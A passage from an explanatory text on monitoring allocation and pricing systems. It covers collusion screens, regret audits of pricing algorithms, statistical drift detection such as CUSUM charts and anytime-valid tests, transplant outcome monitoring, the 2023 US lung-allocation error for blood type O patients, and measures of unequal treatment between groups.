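Xing and Brian point out that randomisation also makes it harder for colluders to check on each other, a benefit the usual calculations leave out. A colluder can see whether her partner got her paper, but not whether he bid on it as promised. In their simulation, the strongest kind of collusive bid succeeded 67% of the time without randomisation. A partner who always bid would fail twice in a row only about 11% of the time, so two failures would look suspicious. With randomisation, which lowered match quality by about 3%, such bids succeeded 31% of the time, and it would take six failures in a row to look equally suspicious. Strangers are unlikely to keep writing dishonest reviews for each other that long.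 Xing and Brian recommend publishing the cap, so that potential colluders know a promise to bid is nearly impossible to check. The benefit mostly concerns strangers, because friends who trust each other wouldn't need to check.

Randomisation doesn't identify anyone, so it provides no basis for a sanction, but it also carries no risk of accusing an innocent person. Because detectors have performed poorly so far, an operator should probably randomise first and use detection to decide which reviews to audit.

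### Screens for suspicious auction bids

In auctions, a screen is a statistical test that looks for price patterns more typical of collusion than of competition. Suppose four firms bid for a city's road repairs and the lowest bid wins. Competing firms set their bids according to their own costs and how much they need the work. A ring chooses the winner in advance, and the other members bid safely above it to make the auction look real. In this invented example, the bids are in thousands of dollars:

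| | Competing firms | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 92, 97, 104, 111 | 110, 114, 115, 116 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 8.2% | 2.3% |
| Gap between the two lowest bids | 5 | 4 |
| Range of the losing bids | 14 | 2 |

The ring's losing bids are close together, and the winning bid is well apart from them. Over many auctions, an operator can also check whether the firms take turns winning and whether the winning price stays the same while the cost of asphalt changes. One firm's bids, viewed alone, might look reasonable in all of these auctions.

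Honest firms can produce the same patterns. If all four buy asphalt from one supplier, their costs and bids will be similar, and a published cost estimate may also lead firms to bid close to the same figure. A ring that knows about the screen can spread out its losing bids to avoid detection, since it never intended them to win. Some electricity markets automatically cap bids that look too high, but in most auctions investigators should use a screen only to decide where to look for other evidence, such as emails or subcontracts between the winner and the losers.

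### Auditing a seller's regret

Pricing software makes collusion harder to prove, because two algorithms might learn to keep prices high without anyone agreeing to it. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test of the data that a seller's algorithm collects. The test measures regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by acting differently in the same market conditions. A competitive seller should have low regret, because it should not keep passing up profitable price cuts.

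Suppose two sellers compete for 100 customers a day. Each unit costs them $4, and they set prices in whole dollars. At equal prices, each seller gets 50 customers. A seller who is $1 cheaper gets 80, and one who is at least $2 cheaper gets all 100. The rival charges $10 on half the days and $6 on the other half, and the seller under audit always matches the rival's price.

| Price both charge | Seller's daily profit | Profit if it had charged $9 |
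|---|---|---|
| $10 | $300 | $400 |
| $6 | $100 | $0 |
| Average | $200 | $200 |

No single price, used every day, would have earned the seller more than $200 on average, so by that measure it has no regret. But on the days when it charged $10, a price of $9 would have earned $100 more. Calibrated regret includes this loss because it compares each price the seller used with other prices on those same days. Here it averages $50 a day, all from the $10 days. On the days when it charged $6, the seller has no regret, since $5 would have earned $80 and $7 would have earned $60.

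Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that if an algorithm passes only the single-price test, a rival can manipulate it into charging more than the competitive price. This is a strong reason to use the stricter measure.

An auditor also needs to know what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The original method required the algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being used. The refined version instead assumes the highest regret that fits the data. If the seller in the example never tried $9 against a rival at $10, the auditor might know only that it would have sold between 50 and 100 units, for a profit between $250 and $500. The auditor would then assume a profit of $500, which gives a regret of $200 on those days. This gives sellers a reason to collect data that could clear them.

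A seller can fail the audit without having colluded, because its software may simply be bad at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues interpret their approach as suggesting a per se rule, under which the conduct itself breaks the law and a regulator doesn't have to prove harm. The regulator wouldn't need to find a secret agreement either, but a firm could break the law just by using poor software.

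A seller can also pass the test while colluding. Suppose the rival charged $10 every day and the seller always matched it. If the seller's cost was $4 but it convinced the auditor it was $8, charging $10 would appear to earn $100 a day and charging $9 only $80, so the auditor would find no regret. The auditor therefore needs to check costs independently. Two sellers who agree to stay out of each other's towns could pass too, because each would be charging the most profitable price for a town with no competitor.

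The same gap exists in the VCG auction described earlier, where the second of two partners bids zero so that the first pays 4 instead of 9. An auditor who looked at either partner alone would find no regret, because the first won at the lowest possible price and the second could not have outbid the first without paying more than the item was worth to him.

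## Detecting a decline in performance

An allocation system can get worse even if every participant is honest, because the applicants and the world around them keep changing. Some of these changes are harmless, and some harmful ones don't show up in the data the operator sees first.

### What can change

Suppose a welfare office uses a questionnaire to decide whether a household is poor. The questions suit town life, so the office misclassifies 5% of town households and 20% of rural ones. If a fifth of applicants are rural, the overall error rate is 8%.

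If the rural share rises to half, the error rate rises to 12.5%, even though the office judges each kind of household as well as before. If the share falls to a tenth, the error rate drops to 6.5%. Statisticians call such a change in the inputs covariate shift.

Now suppose the applicants stay the same but rents in town double. Town families with the same jobs and possessions as last year are now poorer, but the questionnaire doesn't ask about rent. This change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is called concept drift. If the error rate for town households doubles to 10%, the overall rate rises to 12%.

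The mix of cases can also change. In label shift, the share of applicants who are truly poor rises or falls, but the characteristics within the poor and non-poor groups stay the same. If an office misses 10% of poor households and wrongly admits 4% of the rest, a recession that raises the poor share from 20% to 50% would raise its overall error rate from 5.2% to 7%. If the office instead missed 4% of poor households and wrongly admitted 10% of the rest, the same recession would lower its overall error rate from 8.8% to 7%.

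| What changes | Effect on errors | Visible in the inputs alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | Can raise or lower them | Yes |
| Mix of cases (label shift) | Can raise or lower them | Usually, because poor households answer differently |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes (concept drift) | Usually raises them | Not if the inputs stay the same |

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) cites evidence that monitors can drift. Some recent detectors of students who game educational software performed less well on newer data than older, simpler detectors did.

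In practice, different types of change often happen together. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that an epidemic can make a disease more common while mutations change its symptoms. They argue that an alarm should depend on whether a change makes errors more common, not on its type.

The type still matters for the repair, and audited cases can help identify it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests comparing the inputs separately for each outcome. The welfare office would compare this year's poor households with last year's, and do the same for households that are not poor. If a recession has only made poverty more common, neither comparison should show a difference. If families with ordinary jobs have become poor because of rent,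 the poor households will look different from last year's.

### Testing the inputs

Tests on inputs are popular because they don't have to wait for outcomes. The population stability index (PSI) compares the current share of applicants in each band of a score with the baseline share. For each band, the operator computes

(current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

and adds up the results.

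| Score band | Baseline | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that PSI is the most common monitoring measure in financial services, where firms typically treat a value above 0.2 as a significant shift. That threshold is a rule of thumb with no known error rate. The PSI in the example is well below 0.2, but it would be 0.24 if the low band had shrunk to 30% and the high band had grown to 40%.

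The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test adds up the shares from the lowest score upwards and finds the largest gap between the two running totals. In the example, the total after the low band fell from 50% in the baseline to 40% now, and the total after the middle band fell from 80% to 70%, so the largest gap is 10 percentage points. With n applicants in each period, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is about 19 percentage points for 100 applicants, 6 for 1,000 and 0.2 for a million.

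A national benefits office with a million applications a year should therefore expect this test to raise an alarm almost every year. The inputs will have changed, but a shift of 0.2 of a point is very unlikely to affect the error rate noticeably. An operator can avoid most of these harmless alarms by deciding in advance how large a gap would matter. PSI has more trouble with small samples. With ten bands and 100 applicants in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, just below the usual threshold.

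Whether a monitor detects a shift also depends on its input. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that a monitor with a fixed measure detects a shift quickly if the measure matches that shift, but may have almost no chance of detecting it otherwise. For example, a PSI computed on the welfare score would miss a large shift from urban to rural households if both groups had the same distribution of scores.

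No choice of input would reveal the rise in rents. Solozobov demonstrated this kind of failure by adding artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 transactions, some of them fraudulent. A combination of label-free indicators detected every change in the inputs but no change that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud. Fraudsters can exploit this by keeping their transactions similar to legitimate ones. An alarm from an input test is therefore a good reason to audit the kind of applicant that has become more common, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the system still works.

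### Adding up errors with a CUSUM chart

Once audits or outcomes show which decisions were wrong, the operator can monitor the errors themselves. The standard tool is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which manufacturers first used to monitor production lines.

Suppose a system gets 10% of its decisions wrong, and the operator wants to know if this rises to 15%. An error is 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate (0.15/0.10), while a correct decision is only 0.944 times as likely (0.85/0.90). Multiplying these ratios over a series of decisions shows how strongly the record favours 15% over 10%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the weights are

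- for an error, ln(0.15/0.10) ≈ +0.405
- for a correct decision, ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ −0.057.

The chart starts at zero and adds the weight W of each new decision, but never goes below zero:

C(new) = max(0, C(old) + W).

For example, after an error, two correct decisions and another error, the chart stands at about 0.70. Without the floor at zero, a good year would push the chart below zero, and a later decline would first have to bring it back to zero.

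If the error rate is 15%, the sum gains 0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 ≈ 0.012 per decision on average. Dividing the alarm threshold of 4 by this gain gives an estimate of about 330 decisions before the alarm. The average wait is shorter, about 260 decisions, because the floor limits how far runs of correct decisions can lower the sum.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. These averages are approximate and assume that the chart is at zero when the rise begins:

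| Alarm at | Decisions needed to detect a rise to 15% | Decisions between false alarms if the rate stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 260 | 5,400 |
| 5 | 340 | 15,500 |

Raising the alarm level by one point delays detection by about 80 decisions and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. Only decisions with a known ground truth count, so an American state that audits 150 denials of one type a year would need nearly two years to detect this rise with the alarm level set at 4.

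The chart is also much slower to detect increases smaller than the one it was designed for. One error raises the sum by about as much as seven correct decisions lower it, so the sum tends to climb only when more than about 12.4% of decisions are wrong. If the error rate rose from 10% to 12%, the chart would take nearly a thousand decisions to trigger an alarm, and would do so only because of a chance run of errors.

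The chart can allow for some cases being harder than others. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* weights each outcome according to the patient's predicted risk. If the chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled, the death of a patient with a 2% risk adds 0.67, while the death of one with a 40% risk adds 0.36. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the low-risk patient and 0.34 for the high-risk one. A hospital that starts to accept sicker patients should not trigger an alarm for that reason alone, provided the predicted risks are accurate.

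### How transplant programs are monitored

Outside industry, transplantation is one of the fields that have used these charts the longest. There they mostly monitor hospitals, but an operator could use the same method to monitor the software that ranks patients. In the United States, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) began sending the charts to all liver, kidney, heart and lung programs in July 2013. Snyder, Salkowski and colleagues explain in *New Quality Monitoring Tools Provided by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients* that each chart tests whether deaths or graft failures in the first year after a transplant better fit the expected rate or twice that rate.

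SRTR sets a separate alarm level for each program. It simulates 500 three-year charts in which the program performs exactly as expected, then chooses a level that only 5% of them exceed.

Snyder and colleagues also compared the charts with the existing system for flagging programs for official review, which used average results over two and a half years. Of 102 flagged programs, 54 also had a CUSUM signal. Of the 48 that did not, 37 were small programs with too few transplants to produce one. The charts also produced 39 signals at programs that the official system had not flagged. Some of these were probably false alarms, but others may have been recent declines that the long average hid. The comparison can't show how many were which, because nobody established which programs had actually declined.

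In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs the monitoring and follows up the signals. Its *Standard Operating Procedure for Transplanting Centre Following a Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Signal* (2025) lists four possible reasons for a signal: riskier patients, a real deterioration, a bad run of cases, or pure chance. The centre usually has four to six weeks to explain each death or failed graft that contributed to the signal. If the explanation is unsatisfactory or the signals recur, a panel may visit, and in the worst case officials can ask the centre to close temporarily.

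Signals are rare and arrive late. *Summary of CUSUM Monitoring of Outcomes Following Liver Transplantation* (Wallis and Taylor, 2025) records one signal from 48 monthly reports between May and October 2025, and it didn't need a formal response. The signal came in October but concerned transplants up to the end of May, partly because the chart counts deaths within 90 days of the operation.

The choice of baseline can hide a decline. NHSBT's *Updating Baseline Rates Used for Heart CUSUM* reports that the expected national failure rate for children's heart transplants rose from 4.2% to 6.2% when the baseline moved to 2020–2023. The increase could be due to chance, since there were only 117 transplants, or to a broader definition of failure. But if performance did decline, the new charts would treat the higher failure rate as normal. A hospital's own record can also be a lenient baseline. The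 failure rate was 13.3% in Newcastle and 1.7% at Great Ormond Street in London, without adjustment for how ill the children were. NHSBT therefore compares every heart centre with the national rate, and adds a second chart based on a centre's own record only if that record is better.

*Developing CUSUM Charts for Monitoring Transplant Outcomes* (Snyder, Salkowski and Wey, 2019) recommends a very low false alarm rate when a signal could close a program, even though this means missing more real declines or detecting them later. France planned to respond to signals with a review by other doctors, and accepted a false alarm rate of 10% to 40%, depending on the centre. SRTR has since extended its charts to cover how often programs accept the organs they are offered, which affects allocation more directly.

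### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Many operators run an ordinary statistical test every month instead of using a CUSUM chart. At the 5% level, twelve monthly tests on separate data have a 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that with daily tests, a false alarm during the year is almost certain.

Testing all the data gathered so far, instead of only the latest month, slows the increase in false alarms but does not prevent it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated an ordinary test with a 10% false alarm rate. The test kept to that rate when they ran it once, but quickly exceeded it when they ran it repeatedly as the data came in. Making each test stricter can bring the rate back within 10%, but the usual correction does not account for the overlap between successive tests, so it makes real declines harder to detect.

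*Who Drifted* (2026) tests methods for detecting drift in a language model that grades another system's output. A rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs without drift on one dataset and 67% on another. After calibration, Page-Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM chart, raised false alarms in 8% and 3% of such runs, but it detected one subtle change in the grader in only 8% and 40% of runs.

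### Tests that allow any number of looks

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. The idea is easiest to see as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above 10%. Each error multiplies her money by 1.5, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.944. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

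0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1,

so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, she loses on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality says that in a fair or losing game, where her money can't go below zero, the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20. An operator who raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life.

The CUSUM chart uses the same multipliers, but its floor at zero tops the gambler's money up to $1 whenever it falls below that. The top-ups keep the chart ready to detect a new decline, but they also guarantee an eventual false alarm. Without them, a long good period leaves the gambler with almost no money. If the error rate rises to 15% at the start, she needs about 250 decisions to reach $20. If it rises after 1,000 decisions at 10%, she typically needs about 1,100 more.

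Farran deals with this by dividing the dollar among many gamblers who start at different times. A gambler who starts just before the decline has not yet lost any money, but later gamblers get smaller shares of the dollar. In 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it, this monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the rest. The monitor took an average of 77 cases to detect a sudden change that affected all the inputs, but 1,919 to detect one that began in a small part of the population and spread.

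ADWIN, a simpler method, did better in this benchmark. It raised false alarms in 0.9% of streams and took 27 and 115 cases to detect the same two changes. It has no lifetime guarantee, however, so its false alarm rate might not stay as low over a longer period. Two other common detectors, a repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and Page-Hinkley, each raised false alarms in at least 97% of streams at their default settings. Page-Hinkley did much better after calibration, which suggests that the default settings were the main problem. An operator should therefore test any detector on data from a period known to be stable before relying on it.

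### Ignoring harmless changes

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that raises an alarm only if the error rate has risen by more than the operator tolerates. The test computes an upper limit for the error rate before launch and a lower limit for the rate since then. The lower limit remains valid however often the operator checks it. Suppose the system got 10% of 1,000 test cases wrong, and the upper limit is 12.5%. If the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points, the test raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds 17.5%.

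They tried the test on software that recognises handwritten digits, after distorting the images in several ways. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently raise the error rate beyond the tolerance, but moving the digits within the image did. Moving a digit probably looks like the least damaging of these distortions to a person, so it can be very unreliable to judge from the inputs which changes will do harm.

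One test for error rates that may keep changing tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late decline in performance. If the error rate is 10% for 2,000 decisions and then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't reach 17.5% until 1,200 decisions later. An operator can avoid much of this delay by starting a new test at regular intervals, but this causes more false alarms.

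*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor of the inputs with a monitor of the errors. The error monitor ranks each new error by size among earlier errors. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the monitor tests for departures from that pattern. When the input monitor detects a shift, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones.

The WATCH paper uses the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, for whom the software already predicts well, only the input monitor reacts and WATCH adjusts without an alarm. If the patients are much older than any in the training data, both monitors react. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, only the error monitor reacts, which points to concept drift. The cause is less certain when both monitors react,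 since the relation between inputs and outcomes could have changed at the same time as the patients.

On datasets about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, WATCH detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases respectively, while a comparable test from Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537, 603 and 803. The gap narrowed a lot when both methods restarted regularly to look for a change at an unknown time. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the other test took 111, 154 and 193. Restarting seems to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

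*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a further weakness of monitors that rank new cases among earlier ones. If the monitor keeps adding new cases to the comparison group, cases from after the change gradually fill it and begin to look normal. A monitor that misses a decline early on may therefore never detect it. WATCH stops adding cases once it detects a shift in the inputs, but cases from an undetected shift can still enter the group.

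### Separating the case mix from a real decline

Banks often track a model's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random case that had the outcome higher than a random case that did not. AUC can fall even if the scores mean what they used to. For example, if most of this month's applicants are very similar, they are harder for any model to rank.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured how much of the movement in AUC such effects can explain, using American mortgages and a model that predicts which borrowers will repay early, usually to refinance. For each month, Xu kept the actual loans and number of early repayments but randomly drew which loans were repaid early, using a fixed relation between score and repayment. These simulated months reproduced 78% of the variance in monthly AUC between 2004 and 2015, and 70% between 2016 and August 2025. The estimates are imprecise,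 with ranges of 57–100% and 48–100%, but they suggest that at least about half of the movement would have occurred even if that relation had not changed.

Xu's own test takes the number of early repayments as given and examines which loans borrowers repaid early. If 300 of 20,000 loans end early in a month, the test compares the probability of those particular 300 under a strong relation between the score and early repayment with their probability under a weak one. A fall in interest rates that leads more borrowers of every kind to refinance does not affect the result. A separate monitor tracks the overall level of early repayment.

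In the data from 2016 on, the level monitor first raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained yearly and for one left unchanged since 2015. A test for whether the relation had weakened past a fixed limit raised no alarm for either model. A more sensitive test for any change in the relation signalled a weakening for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a strengthening for the retrained model in August 2019.

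How much each alarm matters depends on whether the system ranks applicants or uses a fixed cut-off. If the odds of default rise by the same proportion for every borrower, a ranked list still has them in the right order, but a fixed cut-off will approve more bad loans than the operator intended. The operator can correct this by adjusting the level of the predictions, without rebuilding the model. If the relation between the predictions and actual defaults has weakened, both kinds of system will choose worse recipients, and this adjustment won't help.

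### Outcomes that arrive late

All the tests on errors need the ground truth, which is available only after a delay. Solozobov calls this delay a blind period and notes that it lasts days or weeks for card fraud but can last years for a medical prediction. A chart that needs 260 decisions to show a decline will therefore show it only once the outcomes of those decisions are known.

Late outcomes can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 12% of loans default within a year, at a steady 1% a month. Only 3% of the loans made three months ago will have defaulted so far, so a chart that counts the rest as successes will show an improvement. An operator can avoid this by comparing all loans at the same age, such as three months after approval. SRTR's charts avoid the problem by adding expected deaths only for the days a patient was at risk.

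Measuring an earlier outcome shortens the wait for results but may miss slower failures. British transplant charts use survival after 30 or 90 days, while the American ones cover a year of follow-up. The British charts can reveal a surgical problem sooner, but they won't detect poor care that causes grafts to fail after six months.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

Some software estimates a model's error rate from the model's own confidence, before the actual outcomes are known. Suppose a lender approves 100 applicants to whom its model gives a 95% chance of repaying, and 100 to whom it gives 70%. If those probabilities are accurate, about 5 of the first group and 30 of the second will default, so the estimated error rate is 17.5%. If the next 200 approvals include 150 applicants at 70% and 50 at 95%, the estimate rises to 23.75%.

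This works when the inputs change, provided the probabilities remain accurate for each kind of applicant. It fails under concept drift. If a recession cuts the first group's true chance of repaying to 80%, 20 of them will default, but the estimate will still be 5. Solozobov warns that such estimates typically make performance look better than it is during this kind of drift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that nobody can estimate a loss of performance from new inputs alone without making assumptions about how the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

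A small number of audits can replace those assumptions. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to predict the correct answers for many cases, then use a few true answers to correct its bias. Suppose its predictions imply an error rate of 8% for 1,500 unaudited decisions. For 100 audited decisions, they imply 7%, but the auditors find 11%. The operator adds the difference of 4 percentage points to the 8% and estimates an error rate of 12%.

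The correction works even if the second model is poor, though a poor model saves little time. One test used images that became gradually noisier, with one true answer for every 15 guesses. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true answers. The guesses therefore brought the alarm forward by only about 40 steps, but a monitor with no true answers never raised an alarm.

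The audited cases have to be a random sample of the decisions that the operator wants to monitor. If they include only approved applicants, the estimated error rate won't cover refusals, because of the selective labels problem. Some decisions also change the outcome they were meant to predict. An operator should therefore keep separate charts for approvals and refusals. Suppose a lender makes equal numbers of each, with an error rate of 10% for both, and the rate then rises to 20% among refusals but falls to 4% among approvals. The combined rate rises only to 12%. A chart designed to detect a rate of 15% could take nearly a thousand audited decisions to reveal that rise, while a chart for refusals alone would typically reveal the rise among refusals after fewer than 150 audited refusals.

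## Detecting unequal treatment of groups

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups, so an operator has to calculate the rate for each group separately. The operator also has to choose which rate to calculate, because the obvious choices can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Measures that disagree

The simplest measure is the allocation rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the good. An operator can calculate it from the log without knowing who was entitled. Audits are needed to establish entitlement before an operator can calculate the two error rates, which are the share of entitled people the system refuses and the share of everyone else it approves. Where people queue for the good, an operator can also compare how long equally needy members of each group wait.

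Suppose a housing office receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who need a home | 600 | 300 |
| Applicants approved | 580 | 340 |
| Needy applicants refused | 10% | 10% |
| Other applicants approved | 10% | 10% |
| Approvals that went to someone in need | 93% | 79% |

The error rates are identical for both groups, so a person in need has the same chance of getting a home in either. But the office approves 58% of group A and 34% of group B, which looks like bias against B. A fifth of B's approvals also went to people who didn't need a home, which could look like bias in B's favour.

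To equalise the allocation rates, the office would have to refuse more people in A who need a home or approve more people in B who don't. Raising B's share of correct approvals to 93% would make the error rates unequal. As long as need differs between the groups and the office makes both kinds of mistake, some of these measures will differ.

Average waiting times can mislead too. Suppose urgent cases wait 2 months in group A and 3 in group B, and non-urgent cases wait 6 months in A and 7 in B. Members of B wait longer at each level of need. But if 20% of A's cases are urgent and 60% of B's are, the average wait is 5.2 months for A and 4.6 for B.

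When a good is meant for people in need, an operator should usually judge bias by comparing error rates and waiting times between groups at equal need. The allocation rate is still useful as an early alarm because it can be calculated before any audit. Error rates are only as reliable as the assessments of need used to calculate them. If inspectors underrate need in group B, the office can refuse many needy people in that group and still appear to treat both groups alike.

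### The lung score and blood type O

In March 2023, the American organ network began ranking lung transplant candidates by a single score out of 100. Until then it had sorted them into classes, such as people within 250 nautical miles who had the same blood type as the donor, and ranked them by a medical score within each class.

The change mattered most to patients with blood type O, who make up about half of the waiting list. They can generally accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients of every other type can accept those lungs too. Once the classes were gone, type O patients had to compete with everyone else for type O lungs. To compensate, the new score gave type O patients 0.4550 points, type B 0.2439, type A 0.0455 and type AB none.

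A simulation had predicted that type O patients would get more transplants under the new score. According to OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*, they received 276 in the first three months, down from 308 in the three months before. That drop could easily be chance, since it is only 1.3 times the typical chance difference. But lung transplants as a whole rose by 15.9%, and if type O transplants had risen as much, these patients would have received about 357. OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that they received 601 in the first six months, down from 646 in the six months before.

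The network traced the cause to the simulation, which had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) states that this led the designers to overestimate how many transplants type O patients would get. As a result, they gave type O candidates too few points. The live software screened for blood type correctly, as OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* points out, so the mistake didn't send anyone an incompatible lung. The designers could have caught it before launch by checking that the simulation's output contained no incompatible transplants.

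The new points took effect on 27 September 2023, after a special two-week public comment period. Type O candidates now get 5.0000 points, type B 2.2382 and type A 0.3032.

Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared three periods of about five and a half months each. These are their results for type O, with the shares of all transplants worked out from their counts:

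| Type O patients | Before the new score | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 570 | 568 | 674 |
| Share of all lung transplants | 45.9% | 40.3% | 49.9% |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 256 | 218 | 263 |
| Median days to transplant | 45 | 55 | 49 |
| Deaths or removals for being too sick, per 100 patient-years | 25.7 | 17.4 | 18.0 |
| Share of type O donors' lungs that went to type O patients | 85.7% | 74.2% | 88.9% |

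An operator that watched only the number of type O transplants would have seen no change between the first two periods, and one that watched deaths would have seen an improvement. The harm shows up in the share of transplants, the transplant rate and the wait. Deaths may have fallen because the new score gave more weight to urgent cases, but the estimates are imprecise, with a 95% range of 19 to 33 before the change and 13 to 23 after it.

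Type O patients returned to their old transplant rate, but the rate for type A patients had meanwhile risen from 324 to 437. Type O patients' rate was 79% of type A's before the new score, 46% under the first version and 60% under the corrected one, so the correction closed less than half of the gap that the new score had opened between the two groups.

Whether the remaining gap is bias depends on what the score is for. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues argue in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (2025) that the score's designers never meant it to equalise transplant rates between blood types. Blood type counts for at most 5 points, while urgency and expected survival together count for up to 50. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the correction raised the transplant rate for type O by 29% and did not significantly change the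 rates for the other types.

### How much harm, and who was told

The network and its critics disagreed about how many patients were affected. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the network put the shortfall at roughly 35 type O transplants in the first three months and did not raise the estimate in its six-month report. A team at the University of Colorado calculated 138. Lyden and colleagues later estimated that type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants if the corrected points had applied from the start.

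Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of baseline. In Weiss and Hawkins's middle period, when the first version was in force, type O patients would have received 78 more transplants at their old 45.9% share, or 134 more at the 49.9% share they got after the correction. The second figure may overstate the harm, because the waiting list after the correction contained more type O patients whom the first version had passed over.

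The number of deaths is even harder to establish. In an analysis they call exploratory, Lyden and colleagues estimate that the corrected points would have led to 4.6 fewer deaths among type O patients and 4.8 more among types A and B, so the total would hardly have changed. The mistake still did harm, because patients lost priority through a fault that nobody intended. The estimate also comes from the same registry as the original simulation, and one researcher worked on both.

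In January 2024, the leaders of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons complained that the network had placed the problem in the middle of its six-month report instead of at the top. They called the disclosure "hidden in plain sight" and asked for a supplement stating how many patients were affected. According to the Chicago Tribune, the network replied that its monitoring had "worked as intended" and that it had told the people concerned. It added that nobody can accurately predict who would have lived or received a transplant under another policy. It also refused to release its analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encourages staff to be candid.

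The network's defence of its monitoring is fair on detection. It had set the three-month check in advance, broke the results down by blood type and corrected the points less than seven months after launch. Its reply about harm is weaker, because the network could have published a range for the group, as Lyden and colleagues did, even though the effects on individual patients were uncertain.

### How many cases a comparison needs

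Blood type was an easy case because the network records it for everyone and half of the patients belong to the affected group. For smaller groups or smaller gaps, an operator should work out beforehand how many cases it needs. To detect a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% probability, using a test at the 5% level, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

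For approval rates of 60% and 55%, this gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530 cases per group. If the second rate were 50%, about 385 per group would be enough.

If one group is much larger than the other, its rate is known more precisely, so the operator needs fewer cases from the smaller group than it would if the groups were equal in size. Suppose the group with the 55% approval rate makes up 5% of applicants. About 820 of its members would be enough, but the office would have to handle about 16,300 applications to reach that number, which might take a small town years. When a local office reports no significant difference between groups, readers should first check whether it had enough cases to have a real chance of finding one.

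These figures are for approval rates, which the operator can read from the log. To compare error rates, the operator can count only audited cases. With 150 audited refusals split evenly between two groups, an operator could reliably detect only a gap of about 23 percentage points or more if the error rates were near 50%.

A very large office has the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap will be statistically significant. One common remedy is the four-fifths rule, under which a difference matters only if one group's rate is less than 0.8 times or more than 1.25 times the other's. But the result can depend on which outcome the operator counts. If a system approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which is within the limits. But the system refuses 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, so members of the second group are four times as likely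 to be refused. An operator should apply the rule to refusals as well as approvals.

### Fairness tests that run continuously

The formula assumes that the operator collects a fixed number of cases and tests them once. An operator that checks for unequal treatment every week can instead use an anytime-valid test, like the bets on error rates described earlier. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) develops such a test for comparing groups.

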